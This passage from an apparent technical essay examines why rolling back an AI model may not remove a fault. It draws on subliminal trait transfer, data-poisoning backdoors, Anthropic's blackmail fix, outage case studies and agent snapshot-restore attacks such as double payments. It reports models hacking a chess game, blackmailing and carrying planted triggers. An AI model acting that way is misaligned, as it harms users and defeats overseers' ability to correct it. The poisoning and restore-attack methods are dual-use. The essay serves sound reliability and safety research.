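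Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed when teacher and student came from the same base model and not when the bases differed, as with GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Their explanation depends on the shared starting weights. A simplified version runs as follows. Let *w* be the weights both models start from, and let the teacher acquire its trait by a small change *D*. The teacher's outputs then shift by about *JD*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that also starts at *w* takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*JD*, where *η* is a small positive number, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

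*D* · *s* = *η*|*JD*|² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and whenever the outputs differ, it points partly in the same direction. This holds even if the outputs are lists of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so its step need not be related to *D*. The argument covers only a single small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass, so how much passes in practice has to be measured by experiment.

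In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
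| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share a base, though transfer is usually far stronger when they do. One exception is a Pythia student that rose by 61 points although it shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher. Other results between unrelated models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits did pass between models when the training prompts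 covered a wide range of subjects.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained only a small add-on to the student, a method called LoRA that takes less computing power, but disappeared when they adjusted all the student's weights. It also generally disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. They regard the effect as a fragile by-product of the training method. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they adjusted all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

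In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more worrying than a love of cats. In one experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. A student trained on number sequences written by this teacher attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before this training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names. The students never fully matched their teachers. In both experiments, they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which carry more information than the text alone. But the French habit also passed partly through text alone in a separate experiment that used 4.5 million number sequences.

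Transfer is strongest when a developer trains a new version on the previous version's answers and both versions start from the same base. Nobody has shown that the goblin habit spread through text that doesn't mention creatures, and the creature words visible in the training examples are enough to explain it. But filtering out those words might not remove the habit if a model that had it wrote the remaining text.

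### Resuming training from an older checkpoint

After a rollback, the developer still has to produce a new version, because users will want the improvements they lost. The quickest way is to train the older checkpoint again. The older weights may be clean, but if the fault came from training examples or rewards that the developer hasn't changed, it tends to come back, because the new round of training pushes the weights in much the same direction as the last one did.

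Souly and colleagues showed that a clean checkpoint can acquire a fault from the data used to continue its training, although they were studying attacks, not repairs. They took a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through pretraining and free of any backdoor, and resumed training on data that included planted examples. After a short stretch of this training, the model switched from English to German nearly every time the trigger appeared. In their main experiments, they trained each model three times with different random settings, and 250 planted documents worked reliably. A developer who repeated the training on the same data would probably have produced the backdoor again.

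Faults that depend more on chance might not return. But even for subliminal learning, where results vary a good deal between experiments, Nief and colleagues found that randomness in generating the teacher's data mattered much more than randomness in training the student, so reusing the same dataset preserves most of what determines the outcome.

The choice of checkpoint still makes some difference. Anthropic prepared several snapshots of a small model with different early training and put them through the same reinforcement learning. The snapshots that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout. A cleaner checkpoint is therefore a better place to start, but the developer also has to change the material that caused the fault.

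Anthropic fixed the blackmail behaviour by changing the training material rather than returning to an older model. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples in which it declined to misbehave in very similar scenarios, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers to also discuss the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the best of the larger sets and generalised better.

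Training a model on the failure people have noticed can hide a fault without removing it, so a check of the repair may miss it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Rolling back works much better when the fault entered late, through one step that the developer can identify. The planted German backdoor entered this way, so a developer could remove it at once by returning to the halfway checkpoint and leaving out the planted examples. Souly and colleagues instead continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor weakened only slowly. The HH version of GPT-4o partly fits the pattern of a late fault too, since the version before it lacked the new reward signal.

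*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes two errors in the training of Opus 4.6. One was long-running and also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The other exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. A checkpoint from shortly before those episodes would be free of the second error but probably not the first.

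Even when a fault comes from a single known training step, removing that step can leave the fault's effects in the training data. OpenAI could remove the Nerdy reward as soon as it knew about the problem, but by then responses containing creature words were already among the training examples for GPT-5.5. A model trained on those examples could have learned the habit again, even from a clean checkpoint. So before resuming from an older checkpoint, a developer also has to find the data that the faulty versions produced and decide whether to keep it.

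## Faults that lie outside the model

Restoring an earlier version of the model, even one that the developer knows to be clean, won't help if the fault is in a part of the system that the rollback leaves alone. Premise 2 assumes that the rollback replaces the faulty part.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI model to answer customers and issue refunds, and the model starts refunding people who don't qualify. The shop restores last month's model. The table lists the parts of the system that this leaves unchanged, with an example of a fault or damage that would remain in each.

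| What stays in place | What could survive the rollback |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions give the refund limit as $500 when it should be $50 |
| User memory | A stored note describes a customer as "pre-approved" |
| Retrieval store (documents the system looks up) | An outdated refund policy is still among the documents |
| Tools and permissions | The model can still issue refunds without a person's approval |
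| Routing | Some requests still go to the newer model |
| Data already written | Stock records list goods as returned that customers kept |
| Actions already taken | The shop has paid the refunds |
| Users' habits | Customers have learned which complaints get a refund |

If the shop kept old copies, it can restore the first five parts separately. It can correct the stock records once someone works out which are wrong. But it would have to ask for the money back, and customers will remember what worked.

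### Prompts, settings and input files

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the models reason before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25.

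Anthropic released the prompt line on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. When its staff later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. A user who noticed worse code that week had good reason to blame the new model, but going back to Opus 4.6 would have kept the loss. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, which was also a rollback, and it worked because it replaced the part that had the fault.

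Finding that part took weeks because the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the session bug harder to find. An operator that must decide what to revert within the first hour will seldom have this kind of information.

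Input data can cause similar trouble, especially when a program keeps regenerating it. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, described an outage on 18 November 2025 that disrupted much of that traffic for about three hours. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file listing the roughly 60 traits it considers, and a database query regenerates the file every five minutes. That morning, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The file grew past a limit of 200 traits, and the software that loaded it crashed.

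At 13:05, Cloudflare engineers moved two affected services back to an earlier version of the proxy, the program that handles traffic. This reduced the damage, but the earlier version also mishandled the bad file. It gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

The engineers fixed the outage by stopping the program that generated the file and then distributing an old copy. If they had restored the old copy but left the generator running, a new bad file could have replaced it within minutes. At first, only some of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering for short periods. Someone who rolled back the proxy just before a good file arrived could have wrongly credited the rollback for the recovery.

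### How often the cause is outside the model

In *How ML Breaks*, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages in an older kind of AI system. It was one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that repeatedly collects data, trains models on it and puts them into service. Most of the outages had more to do with the difficulty of running one system across many computers than with machine learning.

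McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports from the review that 30% of the causes were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Papasian and Underwood asked separately whether each outage involved machine learning and whether it involved distribution, so the percentages need not add up to 100. McGlohon's examples of typical causes are badly tested releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, writes that once models are stable, problems with the quality of their output often come from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or the serving configuration.

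Recent lists of causes also include many outside the model. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes. One concerns the model, and the others are bad data, changed data formats, changes at the source of the data, infrastructure, and scheduling. The paper gives no figures for how common each class is. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is a survey of people who run machine-learning systems. Problems with the accuracy of a model's output made up 38% of the issues in the survey. Respondents named causes including misconfigured cloud services, faulty updates and old code.

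These figures don't give a rate for misbehaving chatbots. Google's engineers were counting outages, and a chatbot that flatters its users is running normally by the measures used in an outage review. The faults behind the goblins and the blackmail in the previous section were in the weights. Still, given these figures, an operator who sees bad output and knows nothing else should not assume that the latest model caused it.

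A rollback can also fail because the software around the model has changed. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on the experience of Google engineers, describes an outage in a worldwide service whose newer models needed features that the software on the production servers lacked. The same mismatch slowed the rollback and probably lengthened the outage. Google now encourages an automatic compatibility check before every rollback as well as every release.

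### Knight Capital

A mismatch between restored software and its surroundings can do far more damage than a delay. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute error. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the error happened.

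1. Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the exchanges to fill it. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was full.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another place in the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
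3. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no setting that switched the function on.
4. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.
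5. On 1 August, orders for the new programme arrived with the flag set. Seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which went on sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders were full.

The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

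Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started on the first day of a new release, but it made the problem worse. Those servers still had the Power Peg code, so flagged orders now activated it there too.

The old program had been harmless for years because Knight had stopped using the flag. By 1 August flagged orders were coming in, and uninstalling the new code restored July's software but did not stop those orders. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault in Power Peg had been dormant since 2005, and the rollback made it active on seven more machines. Knight's engineers were relying on a last known-good state that had been safe only when no orders carried the flag.

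Hilton's method of splitting a risky change into steps would have helped Knight. The company could first have released a version that deleted Power Peg and ignored the flag, confirmed that all eight servers had it, and only then released the new function. Going back one version would then have been safe. The SEC also found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders whichever version of the code was sending them.

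An AI operator can create the same kind of mismatch by rewriting the system prompt and tools for a new model and then restoring only the old model. The old model then runs with a prompt and tools it may never have been tested with.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of leftover test data. It had used the data in a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using it to generate prices. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but the SEC found that the firm had not considered the wider problem of systems that send erroneous orders.

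### Restoring an agent partway through a task

AI agents leave more behind than simple chatbots do because they store information for later use and act on other systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep state between sessions. This state includes memories, unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials and the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted.

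Data stored outside the model can still misdirect it after a rollback. A saved credential may keep working long after the user meant it to expire. A summary from months ago can override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. An attacker can use one ordinary conversation to plant a false memory that takes effect much later.

Research on undoing such damage is scarce. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored state, while only 27 exposed any mechanism for rolling it back. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the state had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The sample doesn't cover the whole field, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the shortage is probably real.

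The software frameworks that run agents often save snapshots of a task so that it can continue after an interruption. Restoring a snapshot is a rollback in the older sense of returning to a saved state, and the model may stay the same throughout. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks in each of five frameworks, restored one randomly chosen snapshot from each run, and then looked for five kinds of failure.

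| What goes wrong | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot omits part of the agent's state | The agent's notes say it has validated a file, but a crash has replaced the file with an unvalidated one | 67.2% |
| The snapshot combines parts from different moments | The conversation records that the tests passed, but the files date from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
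| The agent gets a different result the second time | A random selection of tests misses the defect that the first selection caught | 67.7% |
| The snapshot has no record of an outside action | The agent requests a second credential, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it | 2.3% |

The rates are high partly because Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could have changed the outcome of the task, whether or not it did harm. But they also built attacks on a sample of 30 mismatches, and all 30 succeeded, which shows that the mismatches can be dangerous. The last figure is low mainly because few of the test tasks involved lasting actions on outside services. Agents that handle payments or email would have many more chances to fail in this way.

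Rollback results depend heavily on how much a framework saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's own records but not the files it works on, and they had omissions in about 90% of runs. Cline saves files and task history but lets users restore one without the other, and it combined parts from different moments in 249 of 347 runs. E2B saves a whole virtual computer, including its files and working memory, and had neither problem. Even so, the outside world had changed in 55 of its runs, and the agent got a different result in 175.

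One of the attacks on Cline shows how a change outside the agent can redirect a harmless action. The agent was setting up mail forwarding on a test mailbox, and later switched the mail service to a real mailbox to inspect it. A user then restored the earlier task history. The agent's task was again to forward mail from the test mailbox, but the mail service was still connected to the real one, so the agent started forwarding someone's email.

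Another attack made an agent pay an invoice twice. With an invoice of $1,000, it works like this:

1. The user approves the payment, and the framework saves a snapshot that lists the invoice as approved and unpaid.
2. The agent submits the payment, and the payment service transfers $1,000.
3. The agent asks another service for a receipt, and the request fails. The framework treats payment and receipt as a single step and saves its next snapshot only when the whole step is complete, so it has no saved record of the transfer.
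4. The framework restores the last snapshot, in which the invoice is still approved and unpaid.
5. The agent pays again. The user has approved $1,000 and spent $2,000.

In the attack, the receipt service's failure was deliberate, but an ordinary network fault at that moment would have the same result. Rolling back to an earlier version of the model would not help, because any model that followed the saved instructions would pay the invoice.

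Recording the payment before making it replaces one error with another. If the system fails between the two, the restored agent finds a record of a payment that never happened and leaves the invoice unpaid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the record each time. Acting first led to errors in 90 cases and recording first in 93. Because the failure always came at the worst moment, these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in normal use.

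An outside service can help prevent duplicate payments. The agent can attach a unique number to the payment and save that number in the snapshot before it pays. If it submits the same number again, the payment service detects the duplicate and does not transfer the money again. This works only where the service offers such a check, and many services that agents use may not.

People also react to a failure, and restoring the software does not reverse their reactions. After Cloudflare distributed the good file at 14:30, a backlog of people trying to log in, many of them repeatedly, overloaded its customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. The effects of such reactions can last longer when a system learns from its users. O'Reilly describes an incident in which engineers changed the format of a model's input without updating the model, its suggestions got worse, and people clicked on fewer of them.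 If a company trains its next model on those clicks, the bad period will affect that model even after the company has fixed the original fault.

### Version names that change their meaning

To restore an earlier system, an operator has to know exactly what that system was. This is fairly easy with ordinary software, because engineers can compute a hash, a short code derived from a program's contents, which will no longer match if anyone alters the program. The name of a hosted AI model doesn't reliably identify one fixed system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a provider can change the weights, prompts, retrieval, filters or serving software behind a name without changing the name.

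In April 2025, ChatGPT users could not tell which version of GPT-4o they had, because the model kept the same name before the sycophantic update, during it and after the rollback. Researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis give a second case, from December 2025, when reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action, but it remains unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI replaced it with.

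Providers also offer dated versions, which many customers treat as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether model versions stay fixed, using six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses to the same prompt, sent with the same settings from the same account. With each response, OpenAI returned a fingerprint, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. OpenAI returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each name, when a fixed system should have returned one. The lowest count was for a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The most common fingerprint for any name made up at most 18.8% of its responses.

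A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean new weights or different behaviour. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and new hardware or serving software might be enough to alter it. The company has since marked the feature as deprecated. The experiment shows that a customer cannot use the name or the fingerprint to confirm that a system is the one they tested before. It does not show that the dated models misbehaved or even changed noticeably.

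A customer that returns to an earlier dated version of a model after a bad update may get the old weights with newer filters or software around them, so the customer's earlier test results may not apply. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that signs each response with proof of the exact configuration. This would need new infrastructure and the provider's cooperation. Customers can already send a model the same questions at intervals and compare the answers, but they could not tell from a difference which part of the system had changed.

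## How likely a backup is to fail when it is needed

Even if an operator knows exactly which earlier system they are restoring, knows that it lacks the fault, and restores every part that matters, the earlier system may still get the same requests wrong because of a different fault, as the old program did when it cut O'Brien's name off at the apostrophe. Premise 3 is true only if this doesn't happen.

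Tests or past service often give operators a rough idea of a backup's average failure rate. But a fallback that takes over one request at a time receives only the requests that the main system got wrong, and these are not a typical sample. The relevant measure is therefore its conditional failure rate, which is how often it fails on inputs where the main system failed. After a full rollback, the earlier version handles all the traffic, so its average failure rate matters too. The conditional rate still determines how many of the failures that prompted the rollback will stop.

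### What independence would mean

Let P(A) be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen input, P(B) the same for the backup, and P(A and B) the probability that both fail. The conditional failure rate is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

The two systems fail independently if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The conditional rate then equals P(B), the backup's average failure rate, so the operator needs to know only that average. Bishop measures departures from independence with a dependency factor, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A) × P(B). A factor of 1 means the failures are independent, and a factor of 10 means the systems fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

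If the versions of a system failed independently, engineers could test each one separately and need far fewer tests. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, describe a safety system made of three versions, any one of which can do the job. If each fails at most once in 100 uses and the failures are independent, all three fail together at most once in a million uses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that an engineer needs about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same reasoning, it takes about 460 tests to show a rate of no more than once in 100, and about 4.6 million to show no more than once in a million.

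### Why separate development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs don't necessarily fail independently just because separate teams wrote them. Early advocates of N-version programming had tended to assume that they would.

They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, the difficulty function *t*(*x*) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on *x*. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a team will produce one of four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If the first three would fail on an input and the fourth would not, that input's difficulty is 0.7. Developing the software differently would change these probabilities, and so the difficulty.

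The result takes four steps, in which E means the average over the inputs that users send:

1. A randomly drawn version fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[*t*].
2. On one particular input *x*, two versions written without any contact fail independently, so both fail with probability *t*(*x*)².
3. Averaged over all inputs, both fail with probability E[*t*²].
4. The variance of *t*, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition Var(*t*) = E[*t*²] − E[*t*]². Therefore P(both fail) = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*).

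The first term, E[*t*]², would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Dividing the sum by E[*t*] gives the conditional failure rate, E[*t*] + Var(*t*)/E[*t*].

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins, each of which lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but because both are always tossed under the same condition, they both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

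With software the gap can be far larger. Suppose 99% of requests have a difficulty of 0.001 and the other 1% have a difficulty of 0.5. Out of a million requests, the main system fails on about 990 of the 990,000 easy ones and 5,000 of the 10,000 hard ones. That is 5,990 failures, or about 0.6%. A backup made separately by the same process also fails on about 0.6% of requests. But of the requests that the main system got wrong, the backup fails on about 1 of the 990 easy ones and 2,500 of the 5,000 hard ones, so its conditional failure rate is about 42%.

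Here, the primary and the backup both fail on about 2,501 requests in a million, compared with 36 if their failures were independent. The backup is still worth having, because it rescues more than half of the requests on which the primary fails. But an operator who judged it by its average failure rate would expect it to rescue more than 99% of them.

The systems in the table all fail on about 0.6% of inputs, so you can't see the problem from the average rate alone. In the last three rows, the inputs that aren't hard have a difficulty of 0.001.

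| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of the hard inputs | Average failure rate | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every input has difficulty 0.006) | – | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.6% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.6% | 83% |

Improving both versions can raise or lower the conditional rate, depending on which failures the developers remove. In the 42% example, eliminating every failure on the easy inputs lowers the average rate to 0.5% but raises the conditional rate to 50%. Reducing the difficulty of the hard inputs from 0.5 to 0.1 instead lowers the average rate to 0.2% and the conditional rate to about 5%. In preliminary modelling, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (*N-version design Versus one Good Version*, 2000) also found that dependence between versions can rise or fall as they become more reliable.

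The same arithmetic applies to asking a chatbot the same question twice. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so two separate answers to one prompt are independent draws from the same process. A prompt's difficulty is how often the chatbot gets it wrong. If the prompts' difficulties matched those in the 42% example, a second attempt would fail on 42% of the prompts that the first attempt got wrong.

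The structure of a task can also make an input hard, even if no two programmers make the same mistake. Bishop describes programs that raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly evaluates one condition as false still gives the right answer unless all the other conditions are false. An unrelated mistake in a second program is hidden on roughly the same inputs. If such mistakes can show on only a tenth of inputs, the dependency factor is about 10, however rare the mistakes are.

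Voting among several versions is also less reliable when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for an invented set of input difficulties, none above 0.1, in which an average version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with these difficulties it took 17 versions to reach that level. When an input's difficulty is above 0.5, most versions get it wrong, so adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

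### Backups made by a different process

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions made in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each process then has its own difficulty function. If these are *t*A and *t*B, the probability that both versions fail is

E[*t*A × *t*B] = E[*t*A] × E[*t*B] + Cov(*t*A, *t*B).

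The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each process has difficulty 0.5 on 1% of requests and 0.001 on the rest, as before, but the two sets of hard requests don't overlap. Out of a million requests, the main system again fails on 5,000 that are hard for it. These are all easy for the backup, which fails on about 5 of them. The main system also fails on about 10 requests that are hard for the backup, and the backup fails on about 5 of those. Both fail on about one of the remaining requests. The backup therefore fails on about 11 of the 5,990 requests it takes over. Its conditional failure rate is about 0.18%, less than a third of its average rate.

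The result depends heavily on what share of the main system's hard requests are also hard for the backup. The next table shows the result for different shares.

| Overlap between the hard requests | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 21% |
| Complete | 42% |

Only 1% of requests are hard for each system. If the two sets were unrelated, about 1% of the requests that are hard for one system would also be hard for the other, and the backup would fail at exactly the independent rate. Even a 10% overlap makes the backup about seven times as likely to fail when it is needed as it is on average.

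Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Buying from a different supplier does not guarantee a negative covariance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that groups of programs that failed on the same inputs included programs written by different AI agents and in different programming languages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than would be expected from their error rates.

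There is still a good reason to prefer a different process. Littlewood and Miller proved that if two versions from process A would fail together as often as two from process B, then one version from each would fail together no more often than two from the same process, because E[*t*A × *t*B] can never exceed the square root of E[*t*A²] × E[*t*B²]. The proof covers systems that work as long as one version does. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for a vote among three versions.

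A backup that is worse on average can also be the better choice. Suppose a simple rule-based program fails on 5% of requests, regardless of how hard they are for the main system. Overall, it fails more than eight times as often as the backup in the 42% example, but it fails on only 5% of the requests it takes over. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two methods, each worse than the best available, can make a better pair if their weaknesses are different enough. A very poor backup is no use, however different, because it fails often on everything.

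### Checkpoints are relatives

Both versions of the theory assume that the two developments do not influence each other and share no uncertain influence. Checkpoints of an AI model do not meet this assumption. They may come from the same base model, fine-tuning examples and reward signals, and a later checkpoint may have been trained on an earlier one's answers.

Salako and Strigini extended the theory to developments with common influences, such as an error in the specification or a change of deadline. They were writing about separately built equivalents and explicitly excluded successive releases, so their results do not cover everything that happens between checkpoints. But they do help with the materials that checkpoints share. Each such influence can turn out well or badly, and affects both versions when it does. The probability that both fail becomes

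E[*t*A] × E[*t*B] + Cov(*t*A, *t*B) + E[*C*(*x*)],

where *C*(*x*) is the additional covariance on input *x* that comes from the shared influences.

To isolate this last term, suppose every input is equally difficult. A developer trains a main version and a backup on the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed. Each version fails on 5% of inputs if the dataset is flawed and on 0.1% if it isn't, so the expected failure rate is 0.59%. If the main version then fails on an input, the probability that the dataset is flawed rises from 10% to 85%, and the backup's chance of failing on the same input rises to 4.3%, about seven times its average. If the two versions were trained on separately collected datasets, each with its own 10% chance of a flaw, the backup's chance of failing would remain 0.59%.

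Salako and Strigini prove a general form of this. If two development processes are otherwise identical, replacing a shared influence with two independent ones of the same kind never makes joint failure more likely on average. Removing a shared influence without replacing it may not help, because it may make each version worse. For example, a good set of safety examples may be worth using in both models even if it leaves the same gap in each.

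Using the same tests on two versions can also make them more likely to fail together. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) compared this with testing each version on a separate set. They assumed that testers notice every failure in a test and fix its cause perfectly. If every untested version fails on a particular input, and half of all possible test sets would expose the problem, then testing on separate sets leaves a 25% chance that both versions still fail on that input. With the same set, the chance is 50%, because either both developers fix the problem or neither does.

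The lack of a sycophancy evaluation for GPT-4o had a similar effect, since a fault that OpenAI's tests missed in GG could easily remain in HH. However, Popov and Littlewood note that if tests are hard to write but easy to run, a developer may do better to run all of them on both versions than to use separate tests for each, because this removes more faults from both.

Checkpoints can also inherit a fault outright. Let *h* be the probability that the earlier version has the same fault as the later one and fails on the same inputs, and let *c* be its conditional failure rate if it does not. Its overall conditional rate is then

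*h* + (1 − *h*) × *c*.

In the earlier example of a developer who releases monthly updates and takes 60 days on average to notice a fault, the previous version has the fault 61% of the time. It therefore fails on 61% of affected requests even if a clean version would handle them all. If a clean version would fail on 42% of them because they are hard, the previous version fails on 77%. Rolling back to an older version reduces *h* but doesn't help with requests that are hard for every version.

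Deriving one version from another can also make the two fail on different inputs. A developer who trains a new version on the old one's known mistakes may remove those failures and introduce others. Rolling back then removes the new failures but restores the old ones. A rollback works best for the complaint that prompted it in this situation, because the older version has already handled similar requests correctly. The theory has no general formula for this effect. Salako and Strigini consider one team passing information to another during development, and conclude that the effect depends on what information is passed.

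Two checkpoints may fail together because they share a fault or because the same inputs are hard for both, and the failures alone don't show which. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore adds a manual search for common causes to its statistics on coinciding failures. The distinction matters because repairing a shared dataset may remove a shared fault, but a request that is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data may stay hard.

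### One particular pair

These formulas give averages over all the versions a process might produce, but an operator has one main system and one backup. Two particular programs from a process with a 42% conditional rate might never fail on the same input, or the backup might fail every time the main system does. Eckhardt and Lee note that finding a pair with no failures in common wouldn't disprove their result, just as two heads in a row don't prove a coin is biased.

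The operator usually can't work out the difficulty function either. Estimating *t*(*x*) for even one input would take many versions from the same process, and few developers could afford to train dozens of full-sized AI models. Testing both systems on each category of request is more practical. Suppose both fail on 10% of requests in a category that makes up 5% of the traffic, and on 0.1% of everything else. If their failures were independent within each category, the conditional rate would be 8.4%, as in the second row of the first table. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures within a category to be positively related as well, because some requests will be harder than others, so the operator should treat 8.4% as an optimistic estimate.

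The estimate also depends on what users send. The theory assumes that requests arrive independently and in fixed proportions. An attacker who finds the hard requests in the 42% example could send only those, and both systems would then fail on half of them. An AI agent's steps are not independent either, because an early mistake changes what comes later. Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating a whole mission, such as an aircraft's flight, as one input to a control system, and an operator could treat an agent's whole task the same way.

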